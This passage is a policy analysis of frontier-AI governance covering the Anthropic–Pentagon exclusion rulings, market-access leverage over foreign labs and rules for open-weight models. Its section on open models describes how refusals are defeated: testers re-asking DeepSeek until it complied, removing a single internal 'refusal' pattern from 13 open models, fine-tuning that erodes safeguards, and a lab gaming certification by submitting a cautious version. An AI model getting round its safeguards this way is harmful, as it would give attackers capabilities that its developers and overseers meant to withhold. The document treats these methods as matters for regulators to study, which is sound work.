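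Lin also found little sign of a real risk. The government conceded that Claude was no more dangerous than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect, and Anthropic could not change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The official who wrote the risk assessment was also negotiating the contract, although Pentagon rules assigned the assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. He finished it one business day after Hegseth announced the result. The government also admitted that the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic had no basis in any statute.

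The other statute is broader. It refers to the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" information technology, and it lets an agency exclude a supplier from the agency's contracts and related subcontracts. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld Anthropic's exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The ruling cites restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, which had stopped Claude from doing some tasks for government users. A dispute over the use of Claude in a military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work as needed.

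The courts disagreed partly because the statutes are worded differently and the appeals court was judging a much narrower measure than the ban on all dealings. They also disagreed about motive. Lin thought the government had punished Anthropic for its public statements, while the appeals court thought the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term. Lin's account fits the timing better, because the Pentagon had worked with the same restrictions for about two years and raised no supply-chain concern until the dispute became public. Both rulings leave the Pentagon free to buy from other suppliers.

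Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute defends the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), arguing that a military cannot base its plans on a crucial supplier that keeps control over lawful uses of its product. That is a good reason to change suppliers, though it does not justify telling every defence contractor to cut ties with the old one. The technology trade association CCIA warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeals ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain.

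On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (petition quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing, as it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. Until the court acts, the ruling gives agencies some support for treating a developer's limits on the use of its model as a security risk, even if a self-regulator required those limits.

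### Choosing among the conditions

| Condition | Would it need a new statute? | How soon a holdout would feel it | Who would mostly escape | Main risk of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud services | Yes, for American customers | When the provider cut off service | Developers with their own data centres | Providers could hinder rivals |
| Chip sales | Yes, for domestic sales | At its next large purchase | Google, and developers with enough chips already | Officials could trade licences for money or favours |
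| Compute levy | Yes | At its next bill, but only slightly | Users of foreign data centres | Officials could starve the self-regulator of money |
| Export order | Commerce acted without one, on doubtful authority | Within hours | Developers with only American users and staff | Officials could act without a published standard |
| Federal purchasing | Not for a limited rule | At its next contract or renewal | Developers with few government customers | Officials could demand unrelated concessions |

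The export order was the fastest of these because one official could issue it without a hearing or another agency's agreement. That also makes it the easiest to misuse. A new rule could keep some of that speed by letting the supervising agency suspend a dangerous model at once, but only for a breach of a published standard. The suspension would lapse after 14 days unless a judge extended it. Under that rule, the government would have had to defend its case against Fable and Mythos in court before the end of June.

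Government purchasing is the most practical place to start, because a limited rule needs no statute and at least four leading developers have sought Pentagon business. To prevent a repeat of the Anthropic dispute, the rule could let the government exclude a developer only for failing an approved safety standard, and someone other than the contract negotiator should decide whether the developer has failed. The exclusion should apply only to government contracts and subcontracts, so contractors could still use the developer's model in their other work. This limit would remove most of the pressure that Hegseth's ban created, and a developer with few federal customers could still refuse to join.

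Meta and xAI would be the hardest developers to bring in through cloud computing, chips or government contracts. A condition on chip sales would affect them eventually, but they could train for years on the chips they already own. A ban on releases by unregistered developers would have more effect, because both companies want American users. Cloud reports and levy records would then help the agency find developers that had not registered, without making cloud providers decide who may train a model.

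## Reaching foreign AI developers through access to the domestic market

An American self-regulator cannot inspect or fine a Chinese lab at home, but it can put pressure on one that wants American customers. American financial regulators have for decades dealt with foreign firms that want access to the American market. They require foreign auditors of US-listed companies to open their files to American inspectors, but let foreign brokers that deal only with certain clients stay unregistered.

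### Foreign auditors and the threat of delisting

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after frauds at Enron and WorldCom, to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. Like FINRA, it is a private body under SEC supervision, but the SEC appoints its board and audit firms have no vote. The PCAOB oversees any foreign firm that audits a company listed in the United States or plays a substantial role in such an audit. At the end of 2025, 798 of its 1,444 registered firms were foreign, according to CAalley's *Most PCAOB-registered firms don't do audits* (2026). About a third of the foreign firms (275) did audits of the kind the PCAOB oversees.

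Foreign governments can block inspections in their territory. By the end of 2024 the PCAOB had inspected firms in 58 foreign jurisdictions, but some governments at first refused to let it in. The Accountant once reported that European, Swiss and Chinese authorities were blocking inspections, which affected more than 400 listed companies. The Europeans later agreed terms, but China did not. Its officials said audit papers might contain state secrets, and since March 2020 its securities law has forbidden Chinese firms to give such papers to foreign regulators without permission.

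The PCAOB can revoke the registration of an audit firm that refuses to cooperate with an investigation. Revoking the registrations of the big Chinese firms would have left many listed companies without an auditor, and the firms could not have cooperated without breaking Chinese law. In December 2020 Congress targeted their clients instead, with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. The PCAOB determines whether a foreign government is preventing complete inspections, and the SEC then lists the companies that use auditors there. If a company stayed on the list for three years in a row, the SEC had to ban trading in its shares. Congress cut this to two years in December 2022. Under the statute, published by govinfo, a banned company can return by hiring an auditor that the PCAOB has inspected. If it later uses an auditor that the PCAOB cannot inspect, the second ban lasts at least five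 years.

The PCAOB made its determination against China and Hong Kong in December 2021. By September 2022 the SEC had named 164 companies, and 131 were Chinese companies on the main US exchanges, together worth $760.2 billion, according to USCC's *Chinese Companies Listed on US Stock Exchanges* (2022). In mid-August 2022 five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina, announced they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. On 26 August, Chinese regulators signed an agreement to let PCAOB inspectors in.

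The PCAOB tested the agreement before it lifted the threat. Its chair, Erica Williams, said in a statement for the PCAOB (2022) that more than 30 staff had spent nine weeks in Hong Kong examining eight audits by KPMG's mainland firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm. They insisted on choosing the firms and audits themselves, seeing the working papers without redactions, and questioning anyone who had worked on the audits. Some of the clients were state-owned companies or in sensitive industries, which China had put off limits. The PCAOB withdrew its determination on 15 December 2022. Williams said the access was "only possible because of the leverage Congress created". *Statement on PCAOB's Determinations Regarding Public Accounting Firms* (2022), issued the same day, complained that compliance had taken more than 15 years and an act of Congress.

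The access has lasted so far. The PCAOB published its first reports on Chinese firms in May 2023, and that November it fined three firms and four people a total of $7.9 million, according to PCAOB's *All International Updates*. Chinese companies kept listing in New York, and 286 of them, worth $1.1 trillion in total, were listed there by March 2025 (USCC's *Chinese companies listed major US stock exchanges* (2025)). In October 2026 the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, watched inspectors at work in Shanghai on the first visit to mainland China by a head of the board since the agreement took effect, as Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reports. Washington was stepping up its scrutiny of the agreement at the time, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026). The threat of delisting remains, because the PCAOB has to reconsider at least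 once a year whether China is still cooperating.

In a statement on its 2026 budget, the PCAOB also argues that it has carried out inspections abroad that US government agencies could not. This may lend some support to the case for a private body for AI, since a foreign government might accept private inspectors more readily than officials. But China kept the PCAOB out for years, even though it was private then too.

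An AI self-regulator could copy the PCAOB's three demands by choosing which of a lab's models to examine, reading the full test records and questioning the researchers, but it would have much less leverage. Chinese companies had hundreds of billions of dollars in shares at stake, and they could lobby their own government to give way. A Chinese AI lab may earn little from American customers, and its government is likely to guard its research more closely than an internet retailer's accounts. The delisting law also took two years to produce an inspection, and several generations of AI models can come out in that time.

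### Foreign brokers that stay outside FINRA

A foreign broker can often serve Americans without joining FINRA or letting anyone inspect it. SEC Rule 15a-6, adopted in 1989, exempts it from registering with the SEC, and so from FINRA membership, if it keeps within certain limits. The eCFR's *Exemption of certain foreign brokers or dealers* allows it to carry out trades it did not solicit, and to send research to major American institutional investors and trade for them in the securities the research covers. Under another exemption, described in the SEC's *Supporting Statement Rule 15a-6* (2025), it may approach certain institutions directly if the trades go through a registered US broker.

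The exemption for unsolicited trades is narrow. According to the law firm Carter Ledyard, the SEC sees frequent trades with the same investor as a sign of solicitation, and it counts a trade as solicited if it results from the customer viewing the broker's website. By that standard, hardly any foreign AI company with a public website could claim that it had not solicited its American users.

McCarter & English's *Foreign Brokers Doing Business in the United States* gives the example of a Boston pension fund that wants a million shares of a South African telecom company. A South African broker can sell the fund the shares under a written agreement with an American broker, known as a chaperone. The chaperone keeps the records, supervises the sales pitches and takes a charge against its own capital if the South African firm fails to deliver. The arrangement is open only to institutions such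 as banks, insurers and investors with more than $100 million under management. SEC staff also let the foreign broker's employees visit major institutional investors for up to 30 days a year, but the employees can't take orders while in the country (SEC's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Rule 15a-6 and Foreign Broker-Dealers*).

The chaperone is the useful part for AI, because it gives the regulator a domestic company to hold responsible. The limit on customers would work less well for AI. A large pension fund can look after its own money, so the SEC can safely give it less protection. But most of the people a dangerous AI model might hurt are not its customers, so selling only to big companies would do less to protect them.

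### How the EU binds foreign developers

The EU AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. One test of how much this achieves is a hypothetical Chinese lab with no office or assets outside China. The lab keeps its model's parameters secret and runs the model on its own servers. Foreigners use the model through an app, a website and an API (which lets customers' software send requests to the model), and some companies abroad resell that access.

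Once a foreign lab offers its model to Europeans, it has the same legal duties as a French developer. Before that, it must appoint an authorised representative in the EU by written mandate. The representative checks that the lab has prepared the required technical documents, keeps copies for ten years and answers questions from the Commission's AI Office. If the representative believes the lab is breaking the law, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. The Commission therefore has a contact in the EU and may get early warning of violations, but it can't collect the fines from the representative, because they apply to the lab.

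Some developers try to stay out of the EU by forbidding the use of their models there. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer has clearly excluded the EU and another company builds the model into a product for Europeans anyway, that company counts as the model's provider. The provider's duties then fall on that company, which may well be within the Commission's reach.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a developer to reduce risks or withdraw the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the Chinese lab had a turnover of €200 million, 3% would be €6 million, so the maximum fine would be €15 million.

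The EU also has a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, which describes how a developer can meet its duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The first list of signatories included no Chinese company. Developers that don't sign must still obey the law and show in some other way that they do, for instance by comparing their own measures with the code's. The Commission has told them to expect more requests for information. It will mostly check that signatories are following the code, and may take their commitments into account when setting fines. This arrangement serves the regulator better than the voluntary American schemes do, because a developer that stays out gets more paperwork and no exemption.

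The Commission does not appear to have fined any model developer in its first four months with these powers. Cases under older European laws give a better idea of what might happen to the Chinese lab. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek how it used Italians' personal data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but people who had already installed it could still try to use it. A year later DeepSeek cooperated more with Italy's competition authority, which closed a separate case after the company agreed to warn users more clearly about false answers.

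Fines are much harder to collect. Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company with no office in the EU, has largely ignored about €100 million in fines from European regulators. The Chinese lab could do the same as long as it kept its money in China and was willing to lose European business.

### Certifying foreign models for American use

Thomas relies on domestic companies more than the EU does. The July plan would bind foreign developers without giving them a vote. It would bar American cloud hosts, API resellers and deployers (the companies that offer a model to users) from providing a foreign model until the self-regulator had certified the version they used. The American company would be responsible, much like a chaperone broker. Downloadable foreign models need separate treatment because the original developer may have no role in how others run them.

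The government has used domestic intermediaries against foreign software before, and they can cut off a product quickly if the government wants them to. In June 2024 the Commerce Department banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software to Americans, even through resellers. A law passed the same year set penalties of up to $5,000 per user for app stores and hosting companies that kept supporting TikTok under Chinese control. Apple and Google removed the app within hours of the deadline in January 2025, but President Trump then put off enforcing the law for a year while his administration arranged a sale.

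Unlike those two bans, which depended on who owned the product, Thomas's would depend on whether the model met a standard, so the Chinese lab could enter the market by passing. The self-regulator would have difficulty testing a model it can reach only through an API. Testers could measure how well the model helps with a cyberattack, but they could not check whether the lab protects its parameters from theft or what the lab's staff do with stronger models. The lab could also submit a cautious version for certification and later serve a different one.

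Requiring the lab to place a fixed copy on an American server would solve the substitution problem, because the host could check that the parameters had not changed. But the lab would have to trust an American company with its most valuable secret, and China might not let the parameters leave the country. Testers could instead use a weaker check: open ordinary customer accounts, repeat some of the tests without warning, and withdraw the certificate if the results changed. Even then, the Chinese lab would face less scrutiny than an American member whose offices the self-regulator could visit.

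Thomas concedes that a determined individual will still get access, but argues that business use accounts for most of the volume and much of the risk. The point about volume is convincing, since banks and hospitals would obey the rule and keeping an insecure model out of their systems would be worthwhile. The argument is less convincing for the worst harms, because someone who wants help with a biological weapon is unlikely to buy it through a company and could reach the lab's ordinary service from anywhere.

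Certifying only the American version makes this worse. The lab could add safeguards for its American resellers and leave them out of the service it runs from China. The self-regulator could instead certify the lab only if every version of the model had the same safeguards against catastrophic misuse. Testers could check this by using the service from several countries. This condition would protect more people, but it would also govern how a Chinese company serves Chinese customers. A lab with few American sales would probably give them up rather than comply.

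### Mutual recognition and access as a reward

Google hopes that other governments will sign reciprocity agreements with the United States, so that a model verified by Google's proposed self-regulator would automatically count as verified in those countries. This would spare American developers repeated tests. Google describes only foreign recognition of American verification, but Thomas reads the idea as mutual, with each country testing its own companies' models and accepting the others' approvals.

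In that form it would suit France's Mistral, which could go through one set of tests near home, but it would do little about the Chinese lab. American officials are unlikely to accept a Chinese safety certificate, partly because China's approval process for chatbots focuses heavily on political content. The lab might instead set up a company in a friendly country with lenient testers and apply there. An agreement would therefore have to make each model the responsibility of the country where the people who control and train it work, rather than the country where the company that sells it is registered.

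Mutual recognition also depends on each side continuing to trust the other's testers. European and American aviation regulators had long relied on much of each other's work when two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months. In March 2019 the Europeans grounded the plane a day before the Americans did, and they did their own review before letting it fly again. An AI agreement would need to give each side a similar right to suspend recognition of a single model immediately, without cancelling the whole agreement.

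Sam Altman's plan, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes it, is for a US-led international forum that would certify countries and companies and use access to frontier models and markets as an incentive to comply. Access to the best American models could be a strong reason to join for a country with no frontier developer of its own. It would matter little to the Chinese lab, because the lab has its own model and OpenAI already does not offer its models in mainland China.

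Altman's forum could still affect the lab indirectly. If India, Japan and the Gulf states joined and agreed to keep out uncertified models, the lab would lose many more customers than it would in the United States alone. Some of those countries might decline if cheap Chinese models were good enough for most of their needs. There is also a conflict of interest, because American companies would gain sales in every country that the forum persuaded to exclude Chinese models.

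Hassabis expects being tested to carry prestige, and in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* he called the frontier label "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset". That prestige might persuade a Chinese lab that wants to sell to cautious European banks to undergo testing, but a lab that sells mainly on price has less use for the label.

### Foreign servers

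The Chinese lab has several ways to serve Americans, and a market-access rule would affect some of them far more than others:

| How Americans use the model | Which American company could refuse | Likely effect of a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Through an American host or reseller | The host or reseller | Most of this business stops |
| Inside an American company's product | The company that makes the product | Most of it stops, if inspectors can tell which model is inside |
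| Through the lab's app | Apple and Google | New downloads and updates stop, but installed copies may keep working |
| Inside a foreign company's product | The American buyer | Little, unless the seller discloses which model it uses |
| Through the lab's own website | Internet providers and payment companies | Some users give up, but others get round the block |

A business could most easily use a foreign lab's model by accident if the model is built into another company's foreign product. An American hospital might buy software from a company in Singapore and have no easy way to know that it sends each request to the lab's servers in China. Congress could require anyone selling AI software to American businesses to state which models it uses, and make the buyer responsible only if it ignored the statement. The Singaporean company could lie, but it would risk losing its American contracts,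 and unlike the lab, it may have assets in the United States.

Blocking the website would take much heavier measures, because users could get around the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be in another country. Stopping VPNs would require a degree of control over the internet that China has and the United States does not. It would probably make more sense to apply the rule only to businesses, though it would then not protect against a determined criminal.

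### Retaliation and trade law

China could do little harm to American developers by shutting them out of its market, since OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models there, but it could retaliate in other ways. In 2025, during a dispute over tariffs and technology, it restricted exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need. Friendly governments could retaliate more directly. If an American self-regulator took a year to certify Mistral's models, the EU could take just as long to examine American models. The United States has itself objected to rules of this kind. In August 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital regulations hurt American technology companies.

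Trade law allows safety rules but restricts how governments apply them. The General Agreement on Trade in Services requires a country to treat foreign suppliers no worse than its own in the sectors it has opened. The United States has opened computer services, which probably include access to an AI model. In the closest case, Antigua complained that American laws shut out its online gambling companies. The World Trade Organization's appeals body accepted in 2005 that the laws protected public morals, but the United States still lost on one point because it could not show that the laws applied equally to American companies taking online bets on horse races.

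A rule that banned uncertified Chinese models but let American ones be sold without a certificate would have the same weakness. Thomas's plan is safer because American developers would have to pass tests too. The government could also plead national security, but in 2022 a WTO panel rejected a broad American claim of that kind in a dispute over steel tariffs. Under a reciprocity agreement, a country may recognise some foreign approvals and not others, but it has to give other interested WTO members an adequate opportunity to negotiate similar terms, so the government could not simply refuse to discuss them with China.

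A country that loses a World Trade Organization case can stop the ruling from becoming final by appealing, because the appeals body has heard no cases since 2019, when the United States' refusal to approve new members left it unable to function. Antigua won its case against the American ban on online gambling, but the United States never lifted the ban. The legal risk to an American AI rule is therefore small, and the main reason to treat foreign models equally is that other governments can copy whatever the United States does.

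Thomas defends keeping foreign firms out of rule-making by comparison with stock exchanges, where foreign companies list under rules they had no part in writing. But an exchange earns fees from the companies it lists and does not compete with them, while some governors of an AI self-regulator would come from labs that would gain if a cheaper foreign model failed its tests. Thomas also argues that foreign nationals cannot get the security clearances needed for sensitive tests, but foreign firms could accept being kept out of classified tests and still vote. Thomas's remaining reason, that Congress would never let a Chinese firm vote on American rules, does not apply to Cohere in Canada or Mistral in France.

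The self-regulator's permanent staff, not its industry governors, should decide whether a foreign model passes, using the same published tests and deadlines that apply to American models. A rejected developer should be able to appeal to the supervising agency without having an American office. Cohere's chief executive, who has accused the big American labs of forming a cartel, would have more reason to trust a rejection if none of those labs had taken part in the decision.

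## Reaching developers that publish their model weights

A self-regulator can order a member to switch off a closed model, but it cannot recall the copies of an open-weight one. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter supporting open models from more than 200 companies and groups, concedes that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace.

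Market pressure is weak too. Unlike a foreign lab that sells access to a closed model, one that gives its weights away may earn nothing from the American banks and hospitals that run them, so it would lose little if they stopped. Some publishers are not companies. When EleutherAI published a model with 20 billion parameters in 2022, it was a group of volunteers who organised on the chat service Discord. Volunteers probably can't pay for a frontier training run, but they can afford to modify someone else's model, and a self-regulator would struggle to find out who they were.

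Meta and Amazon also publish weights, and they are much easier to reach because they have American offices and plenty of revenue. A compulsory scheme that exempted them for publishing their weights would let other developers escape its duties by publishing theirs. The White House made a similar exemption in August 2026, when it left American open-weight models out of its voluntary review of new models, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, adds that officials had no plans to publish the framework. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that they might still review an open model later if its abilities jumped. By then, its weights could be on thousands of computers, and the developer could not take them back.

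### How far open models trail closed ones

At the end of 2026, open models are roughly three to seven months behind closed ones, depending on the skill. A self-regulator therefore can't ignore open models and still cover every dangerous model for long, as it could if they were years behind.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached its score on a broad index. On 3 December the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, although Amazon had released it only two days earlier. The lag grows daily until someone publishes a better open model. Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out in November.

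Open models are further behind at hacking. In October, the research group Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months, based on GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had measured four to seven months in July. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* bases the shorter figure on 70 narrow tasks and the longer one on simulated attacks on whole networks. AISI's tests through most of 2025 had shown a gap of six to ten months, so open models had been catching up.

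Some published figures may understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on LessWrong, compares 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train, deliberately or not, on material that resembles a public test, but this is harder to do for a test they have never seen.

If open developers stay outside the scheme, a self-regulator can delay the spread of a dangerous skill by some months but cannot prevent it. Even in software, where defenders can respond fastest, they have little time to spare. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at about $1,000 for each of six releases.

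Safeguards trained into an open model add little time. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. Someone with the weights can go further. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found a single pattern in a model's internal activity that accounts for most of its refusals. Removing it stopped 13 open chat models from refusing most harmful requests.

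### Four places to put a duty

The law could place duties on the developer, the site that hosts the files, the cloud company that runs the model, or the business that uses it.

| Who has the duty | What the law could require | Whom it would reach | Whom it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, before release | Notice, safety tests and a waiting period | Meta, Amazon and other developers with a presence in the United States | Foreign labs that want nothing from the United States, and anonymous groups |
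| Hosting site | Refusing large untested models and removing ones that fail | People who download from well-known American sites | People who use foreign sites, file-sharing networks or existing copies |
| Cloud provider | Selling access only to cleared models | Customers who buy a ready-made service | Customers who rent bare chips and load a model themselves |
| Business that deploys the model | Using only a cleared version and keeping its safeguards | Hospitals, banks and software companies | Private individuals, criminals and businesses abroad |

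The developer is the only one of the four that can keep a model from getting out at all. Tests at this stage should cover what the model could do after someone has tried to make it dangerous, because someone will try. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned the larger one to be as harmful as possible in biology and hacking. OpenAI released the models after finding that even this version stayed below the level it classed as high risk.

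A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that users have less to unlock. According to a summary on AISI's blog of its October study, AISI found that this worked on open protein models, but not necessarily against someone who fine-tuned the model afterwards. A waiting period may be more useful. A developer could sell access through its own servers for three months, watch how people misuse the model, and only then publish the weights. Meta has done this on a shorter timescale, launching Muse Spark 1.2 as a closed model in August and promising five days later to release the weights.

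A hosting site can recognise an exact copy of a banned file from its digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the contents. But changing a single parameter changes the fingerprint, and popular models have thousands of modified versions. Determined users can also get weights elsewhere. In 2023 Meta gave the first Llama only to approved researchers, but within about a week someone had put the weights on a file-sharing network. A duty on hosting sites would still keep a dangerous model away from people who were only curious.

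When a cloud company runs an open model itself and charges by the request, it knows which model it is offering and can easily check whether an agency has cleared it. When it only rents out chips, it usually does not know what the customer has loaded on them, and customers with confidential data would object to inspections.

### Thomas's register of cleared models

Thomas puts the main duty on the businesses that deploy the models. Under the July plan, the supervising agency would test open-weight models at public expense and keep a register of those that passed. American businesses could deploy only registered models. Each business would have to attest, under penalty, that it had not fine-tuned the model to weaken its safeguards or make it more dangerous.

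The agency could test these models without the developer's help by downloading the weights. CAISI has already tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and found that it was probably the most capable open model for hacking when it was released, though well behind the best closed American models. Computing costs could also be low. AISI estimates that one attempt at one of its simulated network attacks cost $46 with GLM-5.2, so its usual ten attempts would cost about $460. Most of the money would go to the experts who write the tests and interpret the results.

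Public funding makes sense for a model whose developer would never pay for testing, and one test would save hundreds of hospitals from each commissioning their own. Public funding would be harder to justify for Meta, which would get free testing while competitors that keep their weights private paid for theirs. Thomas describes the register mainly as a way of dealing with foreign models, and his plan would already bind every American frontier developer. It would be simplest to make American companies pay for tests before release and then list their models on the same register, so that hospitals had only one list to check.

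If a model fails, Thomas would let the submitter pay for a retest with proposed fixes. The submitter will often be a cloud company that wants to sell access to the model. It cannot change the copies already in circulation, so its most practical fix is to filter out dangerous requests and answers on its own service. The register should then list the model only in combination with that filter. Otherwise a business could take the entry to mean that the model had passed without it.

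The agency would also have to be careful about announcing failures, because a notice that a downloadable model gives good help with biological weapons would show potential attackers which model to use. The agency could list only the models that had passed in its register, and tell hosting sites and cloud companies about the dangerous ones in confidence.

The attestation covers only fine-tuning by the business itself, but a business can also download a version from which someone else has already removed the safeguards. For the rule to cover this case, the register must list the fingerprint of each cleared version, and any other version must count as uncleared unless the business can account for the changes.

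The other weakness is that an honest business could sign a false statement without knowing it. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can make a model more willing to answer dangerous requests, so a business could weaken the safeguards by accident. The agency could publish a short set of automated tests for businesses, who would run them after fine-tuning and then attest to the results.

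### One model, a hospital and a private individual

Suppose a lab in Shanghai publishes the weights of a trillion-parameter model on 1 March. The lab has no American office and does not tell the agency in advance. By 3 March someone has posted a version that no longer refuses anything. The agency downloads the original, and by mid-April its testers have found that it gives too much help with dangerous viruses, so the original does not go on the register.

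An American cloud company wants to offer the model because it is cheap and good at medical text. The company builds a filter, pays for a retest and passes in May. A hospital in Ohio then signs up to use the model to summarise patients' notes. It fine-tunes the model on several thousand old summaries, runs the agency's tests and signs the attestation. If the hospital later moves the model to its own servers to save money, it has to run the filter there too or stop using the model.

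The hospital has had to wait more than two months, a significant delay when the best open model is about three months behind the frontier. In return, it knows that specialists have examined the model. The agency could use the same tests to look for insecure code or a tendency to exceed instructions, both of which matter to hospitals.

A private individual in the same city downloads the altered version on 3 March. At four bits each, a trillion parameters take up 500 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the individual rents a standard server with eight of them, which costs $16 an hour at $2 per chip-hour. The rental is far too small for a cloud provider to report under any rule designed to find frontier training runs, and nobody asks for an attestation. Within a year or so the individual may not need to rent anything, since Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough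 to run on a home computer's graphics chip match the performance of frontier models within a year.

Most people who use open models outside a business are harmless, and the scheme would not need to cover them. But a rule that binds only businesses would not stop the few who are dangerous, as Dario Amodei pointed out in a July statement for Anthropic about proposals to ban Chinese open models in American companies. A register is worth having to protect consumers, but only duties that apply before a model is released can do much to prevent catastrophic misuse.

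### What the advocates want, and the replies

The open letter first appeared on 24 July with 25 signatories. Jensen Huang of Nvidia shared it in his first post on X, Fortune (2026) reports. Meta, Microsoft and Hugging Face signed, and so did OpenAI and Google, which sell closed models. The signatories argue that open weights increase competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They also argue that open weights improve security, because more people can look for a model's flaws and defenders can have tools as good as the attackers'. Researchers also depend on open models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, said that losing Chinese open models would be a "big problem for doing research" (Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026)).

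In August, when Meta promised to release the Muse Spark weights, Mark Zuckerberg argued in an essay that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI and that Washington should support American open models against DeepSeek and Moonshot, as Fortune (2026) describes. Meta also announced an independent board to govern its model releases, according to *Meta Reopens Its Models* (Patience, 2026). The board might make Meta more careful, but it would have no authority over what other companies publish.

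Amodei agrees with the signatories about competition and customers' control but doubts that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He argues that an attacker with a capable enough model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence against it would take years. The evidence on hacking is more mixed. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, and its chief, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos of SaferAI, a safety group, replied in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

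All of these companies have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Anthropic loses customers to cheaper rivals. David Sacks has warned that rules on open models could amount to regulatory capture. Hassabis tries to address that worry by giving open-source representatives board seats at his proposed standards body. In July he told Axios that open models could have dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities within 18 months.

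The two sides partly agree. Amodei says that he has never wanted a ban on open models and asks for compulsory tests of all sufficiently capable ones. The signatories accept protections against "real and demonstrated harms", which a good test could demonstrate. They disagree about what should happen when a model fails. If the model is closed, its developer can add monitoring and still release it. No such fix will reliably survive publication of the weights, so the developer of an open model that fails has to keep them private. The signatories call for avoiding "premature restrictions" but do not say whether they would accept that result.

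The government has so far held back. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised possible sanctions on Chinese open-weight labs in July, and that the Commerce Department had earlier considered adding several Chinese labs to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. By mid-October the department had not listed any of them over the alleged copying of American models (Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, 2026).

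### Whether publishing weights is protected speech

A rule that stops an American developer from publishing its weights would probably end up in court. The developer would argue that the First Amendment protects publication, and would rely on two 1990s cases about encryption software.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and the government told him he needed an arms export licence. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech. Three years later a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed by two votes to one. It found the licensing rules unconstitutional because officials had almost unlimited discretion, faced no firm deadline and did not have to defend a refusal in court. But the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion to rehear the case with more judges, so it is not a binding precedent. The government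 relaxed its rules, and the rehearing never took place.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course, but export rules restricted this. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians can. The court sent the case back to the lower court without striking down the export rules, and noted that the government's interest in what a program can do might justify regulating it.

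Model weights have a weaker case for protection as speech than source code does. Programmers write source code that other programmers can read, while weights are billions of numbers produced by a training process, and nobody learns an idea by reading them. The Bernstein panel stressed that it was not calling all software expressive. A developer could answer that researchers do study weights to learn how models work, and that the Supreme Court has treated the sharing of data as speech. The case for protection would be much stronger for a paper explaining how to train a model, and a rule on weights should not cover such papers.

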